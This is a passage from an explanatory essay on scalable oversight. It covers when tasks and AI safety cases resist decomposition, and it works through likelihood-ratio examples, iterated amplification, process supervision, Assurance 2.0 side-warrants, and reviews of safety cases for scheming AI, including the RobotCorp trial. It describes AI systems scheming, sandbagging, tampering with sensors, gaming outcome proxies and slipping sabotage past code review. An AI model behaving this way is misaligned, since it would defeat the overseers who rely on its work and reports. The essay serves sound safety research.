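# Resistance to decomposition as a warning sign in AI oversight and safety cases

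## What it means for a task or a claim to resist splitting

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for them to judge directly. One standard method is decomposition, or splitting, in which the overseer divides a large task, argument or claim into smaller parts, checks the parts, and combines the results by some rule. Sometimes this fails because nobody finds a usable way to split the work, or because the parts turn out to be as hard as the whole. It is unclear how an overseer should interpret such a failure, since the work may contain a hidden fault or may be sound work on a subject that is hard to split.

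*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where it matters whether a safety assessment can be split. An AI research agent has written ten papers, each offering evidence that the next, more capable agent is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Someone, or at a late stage of automation the agent itself, combines the papers into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys that agent. A human reviews the assessment before deployment but cannot keep ten papers' worth of experiments, assumptions and judgement calls in view at once, so the reviewer tries to split the assessment into smaller parts.

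### The parts and the step that joins them

A part is checkable when the available judge can assess it more reliably than the whole. This depends on who the judge is, because a question that a specialist can settle in an afternoon may be impossible for the assigned reviewer. If a part is still too hard, the overseer can split it again. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes repeating this until a human could reliably oversee each subtask. The remaining step is recombination, which means inferring the result of the whole from the results of the parts.

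The task of summarising a book can be split in an obvious way. *AGISF Week 4*, a digest of a 2023 course on AI safety, describes how OpenAI did this with a language model, which summarised each page, then the combined summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. A person can check each part by comparing its short summary with the passage it came from. Recombining the summaries is less reliable, and the digest warns that the method may not capture the high-level plot. A plot thread that appears only briefly in each chapter, for example, may seem too minor to include in any chapter's summary.

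Mathematical proofs are the easiest arguments to split. In September 2026 about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents, working for 88 hours, found a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up". The written version runs to 166 pages, and mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) found it close to unreadable. Few of them think it is wrong, though, because OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. Lean tests each small step against fixed rules, which guarantee that if every step passes, the stated theorem follows. Within the proof, combining the checked steps therefore takes almost no extra work.

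Even after Lean has checked the proof, humans have to confirm that the statement in Lean is equivalent to the one mathematicians set out to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out. Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, shows that the Lean proof also does not correspond to the written one. This doesn't affect the theorem that Lean checked, but it means we can't infer from a passing Lean file that the argument in the 166 pages is right. A reviewer whose job was to judge those pages would have to start almost from the beginning.

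Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) splits its safety argument about misalignment in high-stakes settings into eight numbered claims, some with subclaims. Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely" in the models concerned. Four lines of support are given for it: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the particular training these models had, and an assessment of their alignment. Anthropic grades each of the four as making the danger "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely". Combining these weaker verdicts into the stronger one is legitimate if the four lines are reasonably independent, but doubtful if they share a weakness. Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", concerns whether the list of threats is complete, and hence whether the split itself is adequate.

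In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for the evaluation group METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers who work only from a report can question its reasoning more easily than they can check its evidence.

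### How a split fails

A task or claim resists decomposition when people fail to find a way to split it into parts that can be checked and whose combination can be justified. This can happen because the parts can't be checked, because their combination can't be justified, or because the search missed a split that would work.

The search for a way to split a task may find nothing. Shen, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model Alignment*, note that some tasks are inherently sequential. Sorting a list, for example, takes a number of successive steps that grows at least with the logarithm of its length, however many helpers are available. *AGISF Week 4* adds the 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat "The World", a crowd of amateurs coordinated by strong players. Both examples concern doing the work, however, and an overseer mostly needs to check it. Anyone can check a sorted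 list by comparing neighbouring items. An overseer may also be able to check a long chain of reasoning one step at a time, even if no crowd could have produced it in parallel. This is the idea behind process supervision, which Shen and colleagues also list. So a task that can't be divided among workers may still be divisible among checkers. A failed search also doesn't prove that no split exists, only that a particular person or program, with a particular budget, didn't find one.

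Oversight is sometimes possible without splitting the task. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) presents a method for tasks that are not easily decomposed, in which specialists supply "complementary labels" that mark an answer as wrong. A specialist who doesn't know the right answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one.

In other cases a split is easy to write down, but one of its parts is no easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues give an example from the safety assessment that involves an experiment on a model organism, which is a model that researchers have given a known fault in order to study it. The subtask is to judge how relevant the experiment is to whether the next agent is scheming. It is one of many boxes in a diagram, but experts may disagree about the answer, and a wrong answer can invalidate any assessment that relies on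 the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues say splitting is useful as long as each subtask is easier for humans to judge correctly than the main task, and they consider it an open question how far alignment research meets that condition.

Finally, every part may be checkable and pass, while nobody can justify the step that recombines them. Suppose all ten papers are correct up to their stated uncertainty but assume the same theory of how AI agents come to behave as they do. Suppose also, for illustration, that each paper's method would clear a scheming agent half the time. If the methods err independently, all ten will clear a scheming agent about once in a thousand cases. If they all succeed or fail together because they share a theory, all ten will clear it half the time. The papers would read the same in both situations. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of papers can be dependent even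 when no two of them are correlated, so checking the papers pair by pair would not find the dependence.

They also explain why this problem is worse for safety assessments than for many other tasks. In most oversight schemes, recombination is straightforward. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, and the claim breaks down into a deductive argument. A safety assessment, by contrast, is made up of probabilities. If a reviewer notices that the step joining the parts has no justification, the claim has resisted splitting. It is more worrying if the reviewer misses the gap, because the claim then appears to have split successfully.

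### Four settings

Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes task splitting in its purest form. The research organisation asks whether people can solve difficult problems by combining small, mostly context-free contributions from workers who don't know the big picture. In its thought experiment, a person has 15 minutes to answer a question and can hand out up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves. Each copy may have 100 assistants of its own, and so on. Splits fail here when a worker needs context that doesn't fit into the question.

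A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Other safety-critical industries already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration because new levels of capability bring complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The argument is often weakest at the link between a claim and its subclaims, so some safety cases include a side-warrant, a stated reason why the subclaims are enough to establish the claim.

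Program proof means showing mathematically that a piece of software meets its specification. Leonardo de Moura wrote the first version of Lean for this purpose in 2013 as a Microsoft project, according to Lance Fortnow's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). An engineer splits the proof into small statements about pieces of the program. When the engineer can't prove one of them, the code may be wrong, or the engineer may not have found the right intermediate statement. Length can also be an obstacle. Fortnow mentions the "de Bruijn factor", the ratio of the length of a formal proof to that of the human one. He suspects that it is very large in computational complexity theory, which would explain why people have formalised so few of that field's theorems. The difficulty would then come from the length of the formal proofs and would not suggest that the theorems are false.

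In agent planning, the AI agent that splits a job also does the work. It needs a list of subtasks when the job is long. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey, distinguishes lists that human designers write in advance, such as the software engineer's sequence of design, coding, review and testing, from lists that a language model helps to write. With a fixed list, the model does not have to plan and results vary less, but the list fits badly when an input calls for different steps. A plan may therefore fail more because of the list than because of the job.

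### Scoring a warning sign

Resistance is useful as a warning only if it turns up more often in flawed work than in sound work. The likelihood ratio is the rate of resistance among flawed submissions divided by the rate among sound ones, and a ratio of 1 would make resistance worthless as evidence. A false alarm is a sound claim or task that resists splitting, and a miss is a flawed or dangerous claim that splits cleanly and passes every check. The overseer also needs the base rate, the share of submissions that are flawed.

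Take an invented example. A reviewer receives 100 submissions, of which 10 are flawed, and tries to split them all.

| | Resists | Splits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sound | 27 | 63 | 90 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

Eight of the 10 flawed submissions resist splitting (80%), as do 27 of the 90 sound ones (30%), so the likelihood ratio is 80/30, or about 2.7. Multiplying the initial odds that a submission is flawed, 10 to 90, by this ratio gives 8 to 27. Of the 35 submissions that resist splitting, 8 are therefore flawed, so learning that a submission resists raises the reviewer's probability that it is flawed from 10% to about 23%.

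That is more than double the 10% the reviewer started with, and probably enough to justify a closer look. Resistance to splitting is still a poor ground for rejection, because a reviewer who relied on it would reject 27 sound submissions along with 8 flawed ones. Two flawed submissions would still pass this filter, and the reviewer would miss them if the checks on their parts also found nothing.

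The chance that a resister is flawed depends heavily on the base rate. If the ratio stays at 2.7 but only 1 submission in 100 is flawed, that chance drops to under 3%. If half are flawed, it rises to 73%. When flaws are rare, it is also better to reduce false alarms before trying to catch more flaws. If all 10 flawed submissions resisted instead of 8, the flawed share of the resisters would rise from 23% to only 27%. If only 9 sound submissions resisted instead of 27, it would rise to 47%.

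A single accuracy figure can hide an increase in missed dangers. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had human raters judge 3,957 items from eight datasets, with and without AI help. In one condition, a model split each task into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident of, and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. But accuracy on detailed plans for unsafe actions fell from 89.7% to 84.9%, because raters let more of these plans through. Accuracy on safe plans rose because they raised fewer false alarms. The comparison is observational, so the split may not be the cause, and on one dataset the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, which left raters mostly reviewing its answers. The study also did not measure resistance to splitting. Even so, its results are a good reason to count misses and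 false alarms separately.

### Three views of the failure

One view is that an unsplit claim should not be trusted. Anyone who wants an overseer to accept a claim should split it, and the lack of a split counts against it. An Ought talk, also called *Factored Cognition*, gives part of the appeal of this view. It argues that if a system reasons only in steps that humans endorse, any bad outcome has to come through a sequence of such steps, though it adds that this is "far from a guarantee" of good behaviour. A second view is that resistance mostly reflects the splitter or the subject, so the 27 in the table is the number to worry about, and it may be much larger in real life. A third view is that cleanly split claims can hide more danger than the ones that resist, so the overseer should worry about the 2. Bowkis and colleagues support this view by arguing that training an AI system for human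 approval concentrates its mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

Some of this disagreement is about quantities that researchers could measure, such as whether false claims fail to split more often than true ones when human judges do the checking. Ought has run experiments on a version of that question. Other parts are about what is possible even in principle. If an honest party can always supply an adequate split on request, then refusing unsplit claims has little downside beyond the extra effort. If not, overseers who follow that rule will reject some true claims from people who did nothing wrong. It also matters whether an overseer can find out why a split failed, especially whether the difficulty lay in the task or in the planner, because a warning is far more useful when its cause is known. Acting on the warning can also make it less reliable. Once failure to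 split is penalized, an AI agent under training has a reason to submit work that splits, whether or not the work is sound, and a likelihood ratio estimated before the penalty may no longer hold.

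## The view that an unsplit claim should not be trusted

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, describes the dilemma behind this view in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. In his example, an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that no human can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or refuse it because nobody understands the argument. But an overseer who always refuses permanently gives up "some large space of possible things your AI could do".

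Judging by results may be good enough for an accelerator, since physicists can switch it on and look at the beam. It is much worse when results take decades to arrive, when nobody can undo a bad one, or when the AI can influence the measurements. But few developers would keep refusing to trust unsplit claims. Christiano thinks competitive pressure is, in some sense, the only reason there is a safety problem, because anyone who goes slowly loses ground to those who don't. He therefore looks for a way to make overseers able to judge such claims.

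### Iterated amplification

Christiano's proposal, iterated amplification, starts with an AI that is weaker than a person, so a person can judge its work and train it. As the AI approaches human ability, the person can no longer do this alone. The person then divides the judging among several copies of the current AI and combines their answers. This team should be more capable than any single copy, so it can train the next version of the AI, which supplies the assistants for the following round. By the end of training, copies of the AI provide most of the oversight.

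This works only if two conditions hold in every round. A smarter overseer must be able to train an AI to do what the overseer wants, and the team must stay smarter than its members and just as well-intentioned. Christiano hopes the second condition holds but says it still needs analysis.

Suppose the overseer uses ten assistants in every round and training copies the team's judgement perfectly. The first AI judges as one person would. The second judges like a person with ten helpers, and the third like a person whose ten helpers each have ten of their own, which makes 111 people. The seventh judges like a hierarchy of more than a million people. Nobody assembles these people, but each of the seventh AI's verdicts corresponds to a tree of questions, each small enough for one person to handle.

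If such a tree can reproduce the merits of an accelerator design, the design is no longer inscrutable to the overseer, even if no human could hold the whole tree in mind. But if no tree of small steps leads to the design, the AI did not reach it by the kind of reasoning that its overseers trained and checked. Something else produced it, perhaps a reward for designs that performed well. The overseer sees only the design and its results, which could look the same whether the AI picked the best accelerator or a good one that also serves some other aim. A larger unexplained step contains more choices that nobody has examined. The AI may have no other aim, but the overseer has no way to rule one out.

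### Supervising the process

Ought (2022) extended this worry into a general argument for supervising how an AI system works, not just its results. In a process-based system, as Ought defines it, humans understand how the task breaks down and supervise the reasoning steps directly. In an outcome-based system, training adjusts everything together to improve the final result. An outcome-based business adviser would be trained on returns, so it would learn to choose actions that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser would imitate actions that a human supervisor, using AI tools to evaluate them thoroughly, considers good in advance.

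A system is not process-based just because its parts are labelled. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, consists of three neural networks, one of which looks like a model of how the game unfolds. But training adjusts all three together to maximize reward, so the network that looks like a model need not represent the game in a way a person could check separately. An overseer would be wrong to treat MuZero's diagram as a breakdown of its reasoning.

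Ought gives two reasons to prefer process. First, outcomes are often unavailable. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes unfold in space. Outcomes are also unavailable for decisions about AI policy and forecasts that run for decades. Second, a capable system can game whatever outcome it is supposed to achieve. Nobody knows how to specify an objective such as avoiding all side effects that people would dislike if they understood them, so developers use proxies, which don't fully distinguish what is good from what only seems good. If tampering with a sensor is the easiest way to score well, Ought expects that a sufficiently capable system will eventually do it.

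Process supervision is supposed to prevent this because people understand each component's role and have reason to think the component fills it. Ought calls the result "safety by construction". Ought thinks hidden aims are most likely where a model can conceal extensive knowledge, comparable to whole branches of science that people can't follow. Christiano's accelerator would be a product of such a science.

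Ought sketches a system that would apply this rule to itself. One component proposes a change, such as new weights that improve overall results, and gives its reasons. Another evaluates the proposal and rejects it if the change would leave some part of the system without a clear role of its own, even when the change would improve results.

It is unclear whether anyone would keep such a system. Ought concedes that developers can almost always improve a given metric by training the whole system end to end, and that computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems that unstructured ones later outperformed. A reader of Ought's post suggested that limited human supervision might be better used to specify the desired outcome. The idea has nevertheless survived. *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, a later forum post, notes that since January 2025 it has also been called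 MONA, for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". An AI trained this way optimises only its next step, while the overseer who approves the step considers its long-term effects.

The experimental support comes mostly from mathematics. In OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, a reward model (a model that scores answers) was much more reliable when trained with feedback on each step of a solution than when trained only on final answers. OpenAI did not know how far this would generalise. Picking out correct solutions is also a different task from detecting a hidden aim, so the result supports the view only modestly.

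### What a side-warrant does

Safety engineers make a similar demand without any theory of an AI's possible goals. Many write safety cases in a notation called Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). A claim is a statement about the system that can be true or false, evidence is something like a test report, and an argument explains why the evidence or subclaims establish the claim. In *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014) analysed real cases and derived a small set of standard argument steps from them.

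There are five of these blocks. Decomposition splits a claim into subclaims, for example one for each hazard. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, as when someone argues that an AI can do no more damage than a human employee in the same job. Concretion gives a vague term an exact meaning, calculation works out one value from others, and evidence incorporation connects a claim to an observation.

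Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, added a stricter rule for joining the blocks. They want every reasoning step in a finished case to be deductive if at all possible, so that true subclaims guarantee a true parent claim, because "doubts have nowhere to hide" in a deductive argument. In most existing cases the steps are inductive, so the subclaims strongly support the parent claim but could all be true while it is false.

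They illustrate the rule with a software test. An engineer supports the claim that the test process was sound with three subclaims: the method for judging each result (the "oracle") is sound, the procedure is sound, and the software tested is the software in use. All three could be true and the process still unsound, for instance if the test inputs were nothing like those the software receives in operation. To make the step deductive, the engineer must add that these three are the only threats to soundness. This added claim is the side-warrant, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a side claim. It needs its own evidence, much like a hazard analysis.

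A reviewer can find a missing side-warrant by asking whether the parent claim could be false even if all its subclaims are true. If it could, the author has relied on an unstated assumption, and nobody can look for evidence against that assumption until the author writes it down.

The deductive form also limits how likely the parent claim is to be false. If the three subclaims and the side-warrant each have a 1% chance of being false, the parent has at most a 4% chance, because it can be false only if at least one of the four is. Without the side-warrant there is no such limit, however good the evidence for the three subclaims. A deductive case can still be weak. Where the subclaims are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the confidence in each to get the confidence in the parent, so twenty subclaims at 95% give only 36% confidence in the parent.

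Evidence for a claim must also be more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the oracle in the example did well on the previous version of the software, but the requirements have since changed slightly. Its good record is just as likely if the oracle is unsound for the new requirements as if it is sound, so the record has no weight. This comparison is the likelihood ratio again, and one of the measures that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, devised by I. J. Good, is its logarithm.

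### Defeaters, and a gap in a real safety case

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of a safety case. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence doesn't establish the claim, as with the outdated oracle record. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby ask the team to search for both kinds and record the outcome for each defeater it finds. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the team gathers evidence on a defeater until it can either refute or sustain it. If the team sustains the defeater, it has to change the argument or the system. A developer who applied Assurance 2.0 rigorously would investigate every known defeater before deploying a system.

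The standard for a finished case is "indefeasibility", which means that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some doubts always remain, but a case can still meet this standard if the team has examined them and deliberately accepted the risk.

Reviewers could apply these rules to a frontier AI system after Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. DeepMind argued that a misaligned AI needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own circumstances, to cause severe harm. It argued from tests that the model did not have both. Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing the case. Their paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), reports that the case's argument steps lacked side-warrants, among other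 problems.

One of these steps goes from human employees to AI. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from causing severe harm, so an AI under comparable oversight would need comparable skill. This is deductive only if every route to severe harm involves evading oversight. When the reviewers examined that assumption, they quickly found counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after a bad software deployment sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes. Neither incident required anyone to evade oversight. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the damage from CrowdStrike's update is well above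 it, and one counterexample is enough to refute the assumption.

The reviewers found a similar gap lower down, where DeepMind attached test results to a claim that its test tasks reflect the stealth needed for real-world scheming, with no argument connecting the two. They judged the tests to be moderate evidence that the model fails at those tasks but only weak evidence that it lacks the ability in deployment.

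### RobotCorp

A team that again included Barrett and Bloomfield then tried to build a better case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). The subject of their trial is RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people in car factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent built on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. DeepMind's case couldn't simply carry over, because it relied on oversight inside Google, which customers who buy the model don't get.

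The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code. The team assigns half of this risk budget to harms involving human malice and splits the other half equally between mistakes and scheming, which leaves 1 in 40,000 for scheming.

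For scheming that acts through the robots' code, the team argues over three "legs":

- The agent lacks the ability to scheme. The team took this leg from DeepMind's case.
- Code oversight prevents or catches harmful code before it joins the product.
- Physical controls on the robot, such as output limits that software can't override, prevent harm from any bad code that gets through.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the agent makes one attempt at sabotage and the inability leg gets no credit. If oversight catches 99% of such attempts, the physical controls must fail no more than once in 400 times to meet the 1 in 40,000 figure, since 1/100 × 1/400 is 1/40,000. That 1 in 400 has to hold for code that has already slipped past the reviewers, which may be unusually effective at causing harm. Barrett and colleagues set no such numbers. They require oversight to catch at least a proportion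 E of seeded attacks, but E is supposed to follow from how the three legs combine, which they had yet to work out.

The unfinished steps in the case look like this:

| Step | What would make it valid | What the team still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up the risks from separate branches | Every harm scenario belongs to exactly one branch | A test of the sorting rule on scenarios with mixed causes |
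| Dividing the scheming risk between product code and direct attacks on company systems | The two shares total at most 1 in 40,000 | An agreed division |
| Combining the three legs | Together they bring the risk below 1 in 40,000 | A justification for the number |
| Combining the properties of code oversight | The properties are jointly sufficient and share no way of failing | Evidence for each property, and an answer to the objection that they may fail together |

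The division of the scheming risk also has an arithmetic problem. The claim about product code already uses the full 1 in 40,000, so any risk from direct attacks could push the total over the limit. This is a simple slip in an unfinished draft, but it would be hard to find in a safety case that only described the risk as very low.

RobotCorp had inherited DeepMind's assumption that oversight works as well on AI systems as on human employees. Barrett and colleagues withdrew this side-warrant because they had no way to show that it was false. It contained no quantity, and no measurement bore on it. As they put it, "An argument that cannot fail isn't helping the case". They replaced the side-warrant with the claim about E, under which the attacker codes at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, knows the whole review process, and can spread an attack over many separate changes.

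Four of the ten objections to the oversight argument no longer applied once the team stopped assuming that human reviewers can outdo the agent. The new claim could be tested, unlike the old one, but the team had not yet gathered any evidence for it. The change was still an improvement, because RobotCorp now knows which experiments to run.

Barrett and colleagues did not expect the case to be logically valid at this stage. For an earlier version, they had shown that the top claim would follow if the assumptions and side-warrants held, the evidence was satisfactory and the team had dealt with the defeaters. They expected to drop the inability leg from future versions and considered the case too immature for an overall estimate of confidence. They changed the question from whether to deploy the agent to whether RobotCorp should keep investing in the controls and evidence that a later deployment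 decision would need, and did not claim that the agent was safe to deploy.

### Withholding trust and suspecting danger

They did not conclude that the agent was dangerous either. Barrett and colleagues write that an open defeater shows where a case needs more evidence or argument, but is not evidence that the case will fail. The reviewers of DeepMind's case said that its gaps reflected the state of the field.

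The statement that an unsplit claim should not be trusted can mean either that the overseer has not yet checked the claim well enough to trust it, or that the claim probably contains a hidden fault. The first can be true even if sound and flawed work resist splitting equally often. Suppose a reviewer thinks that 10% of submissions are flawed and will approve one only if the chance of a flaw is below 1%. If resistance is equally common in sound and flawed work, a failed split leaves the chance at 10%. The reviewer must withhold approval, but has no reason to think worse of the submission than before.

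The second meaning requires a much stronger link between resistance and flaws. For the same reviewer, a submission that resists splitting is more likely to be flawed than sound only if resistance is more than nine times as common in flawed work as in sound work. None of the works above measures this ratio. Christiano and Ought argue that training for results rewards gaming, which is easiest where nobody can follow the steps. This incentive is a reason to expect a ratio above 1 for some AI systems, but it doesn't show how many honest systems also produce work that nobody can split. Some proposed rules for AI debate go further and penalise a debater whose split is fragile, which is reasonable only if honest debaters can usually find a better one.

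The two meanings also call for different responses. If trust has simply not been earned, the overseer can ask for more evidence, restrict use of the system or postpone the decision, as RobotCorp did. If danger is likely, the overseer should investigate the AI for sabotage and should probably stop using it for other work in the meantime. Assurance 2.0 and the RobotCorp trial support only the first response.

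### Whether safety arguments can be deductive at all

One objection is that no argument about the real world can meet this standard. Rushby (2017), in slides from before Assurance 2.0, listed two of the reasons: faults and events happen at random, and our knowledge of the world is incomplete. AI makes the standard harder to meet. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that engineers design an aircraft control system to a specification, whereas developers discover what an AI model can do after they have trained it. Evaluators often have no correct answers to compare a model's outputs with, so they argue that it is no worse than the existing system. An outside supplier may also update the model without notice. Lee and colleagues conclude that safety arguments for AI have to rely more on induction and statistics. If so,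 every honest safety case will fail a test of deductive validity, and we learn very little when one does.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they want the steps to be deductive but do not require the premises to be certain. They treat a safety case as an approximation to a proof with plausible premises, so its conclusion is also only plausible. A claim can also include uncertainty. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a claim that the probability of failure on demand is below 1 in 10,000. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) assesses confidence from four perspectives, only one of which is logical soundness.

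In the tests of Gemini, for example, the step from "the model failed the stealth tasks" to "it lacks stealth" is inductive. It becomes deductive if we add a side-warrant that a model with the ability would have passed. Nobody can be certain of that warrant, but stating it lets readers see how it could be false. The tasks might be harder than real scheming, or the model might be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. Adding the warrant doesn't reduce the uncertainty, but it gives researchers a specific claim to investigate.

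Bloomfield and Rushby allow exceptions for steps that nobody can complete. A team may use inductive steps early in development, and later where they are unavoidable, as long as it marks them. They suggest that software could automatically add a side claim reading "something missing here", with no evidence under it, as a standing reminder.

This answers the objection, but it also makes the deductive standard easier to meet than it first appears. An author can turn any inductive step into a deductive one by adding "if these subclaims are true, then so is the parent", and the argument will then be valid whatever its subject. Whether it should be trusted depends on whether anyone can support the added sentence. Engineers know roughly how to do that for a claim about a test oracle, but mostly not for the claim that a model with dangerous abilities would have revealed them in testing. They have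 the same difficulty when the model is harmless.

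## The view that resistance mostly reflects the splitter or the subject

Sound claims may resist splitting almost as often as flawed ones. Resistance would then be weak evidence of a flaw, even if every flawed claim resisted, because the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the share of sound claims that resist. In the invented example of 100 submissions, 30% of the sound ones resisted. If 70% had, along with every flawed one, the ratio would be 1/0.7, or about 1.4, and a failed split would raise the reviewer's probability of a flaw from 10% to only about 14%. People who hold this view therefore only need to show that sound work often resists splitting, even if flawed work always does.

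### Well-meaning people who split work badly

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that anyone who has worked in a company has seen an organisation divide up thinking badly. His main target was HCH, an idealised form of Christiano's tree of questions in which every worker is a copy of the same person and has little time for each question. Wentworth calls it "The Infinite Bureaucracy". Its supporters say that real bureaucracies suffer from office politics, which the copies would avoid. He replies that most bureaucrats are decent people who honestly try to help, but their organisations still divide up thinking badly.

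He blames a shortage of coordination and of good interfaces. An interface is a description of what the people working on one part need to know about the others. Suppose three teams write a program of 900,000 lines. If each team can treat the other two parts as a short list of inputs and outputs, its job is barely harder than writing a separate program of 300,000 lines. If each team has to understand how the other parts work inside, dividing the program saves much less work. Similarly, in chess, "How good is moving the bishop to e5?" is a convenient subquestion because the answer may be three words long. An hour of general thought about the position may be just as useful, but nobody can pass on its results so briefly.

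Wentworth gives the example of a contract written by a lawyer, who knows the law, and a business owner, who knows what the business needs. He would expect an owner who was also an expert in contract law to write a much better contract than the two of them together. He has seen the same problem with software designers who can't code and the engineers who work for them. He thinks people still have no good general solution to this problem, though they have had centuries and strong financial reasons to find one.

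An owner who wants to check the contract has the same difficulty. Whether a clause is safe may depend on a fact about the business that neither the lawyer nor the owner thought to raise, so checking the clauses one at a time may not settle whether the contract is good. This is true whether the lawyer is careful, careless or crooked, so the owner would learn little about the lawyer from a failed split.

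One commenter objected that groups achieve things that individuals can't, and that almost all Y Combinator start-ups that sell for over $100 million have more than 100 employees. Wentworth answered that 100 people also put in 100 times the hours. HCH works only if they succeed without any one person doing a large part of the work. He accepts that production lines and competitive markets split some problems well. But a scheme that depends on splitting has to split every subproblem, and it fails if there is a single one that people can't split without losing a crucial consideration. If, for illustration, each subproblem independently had a 99% chance of splitting well, a project with 100 subproblems would have a 37% chance that all of them split well, and one with 500 would have less than a 1% chance. Nearly every large project would then contain a subproblem that resists splitting, whether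 or not the project is sound.

Wentworth presents all this as one of a series of "uncharitable rants" and says that his considered opinions are usually kinder. He agreed with a commenter who complained that such rants are one-sided and probably somewhat mistaken, but he thought the format was worth it. His evidence is mostly anecdotes from working life, apart from a relay experiment by Ought in which people passed a programming problem down a line. Most of the evidence concerns producing work, which can be harder to divide than checking it.

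### Whether copies of one agent would do better

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, replied that human institutions differ from HCH in two ways that could matter a lot. Real people have different interests and values, even when most of them are consciously trying to help. They are also expensive, so an organisation can't keep adding coordinators. Dai pointed to economists' models of why firms exist, which all assume that people want different things. Without that assumption, most of the inefficiency in the models disappears, and it is hard to explain why large hierarchical firms exist.

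Wentworth had read the same field but drew a different lesson. He thinks a major limit on groups is credit assignment, or working out which contributions led to a good or bad result. Selfish people distort this information, but it is hard to get even when nobody does. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant supported him with an example from a shared house during the pandemic. The residents had spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks. They then let everyone do as they liked and pay the house a dollar for each "microcovid", a unit of infection risk. The residents trusted each other to report honestly, and the price still removed most of the negotiation.

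Wentworth also argued that a large tree of copies would favour catchy answers. Some copy near the bottom ignores its task and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, the copies above pass it on, whether or not it is true. In a big enough tree, the messages that reach the top have been selected for persuasiveness at many levels, even if every copy meant well.

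Dai was not convinced, because distorted incentives are a large part of the problem in existing institutions, and it is hard to tell from them how much trouble would remain without the distortion. Dai was sceptical of HCH for other reasons, but thought nobody had explained why shared goals plus unlimited free labour would not be enough. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, added that an AI team reuses one model for every position, so designers can develop an elaborate working procedure once and give it to every copy. Wentworth accepted that point, but said if so much depends on it, researchers should be testing such procedures on people now.

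The disagreement affects how much an overseer can learn from a failed split. If Dai and Shah are right, a well-organised team of copies should succeed more often than a company at splitting sound work, so its failures would be better evidence of a flaw. If Wentworth is right, such a team should often fail on sound work too.

### Knowledge that comes up only when something prompts it

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher with a background in engineering, has a different reason for doubt. He thinks a person's understanding consists of a vast number of small models running in parallel, each contributing only when a relevant situation triggers it. A programmer can get by with the false rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac because other models handle the exceptions. One is triggered by file paths, another by user-interface code, and another by calls to a system library.

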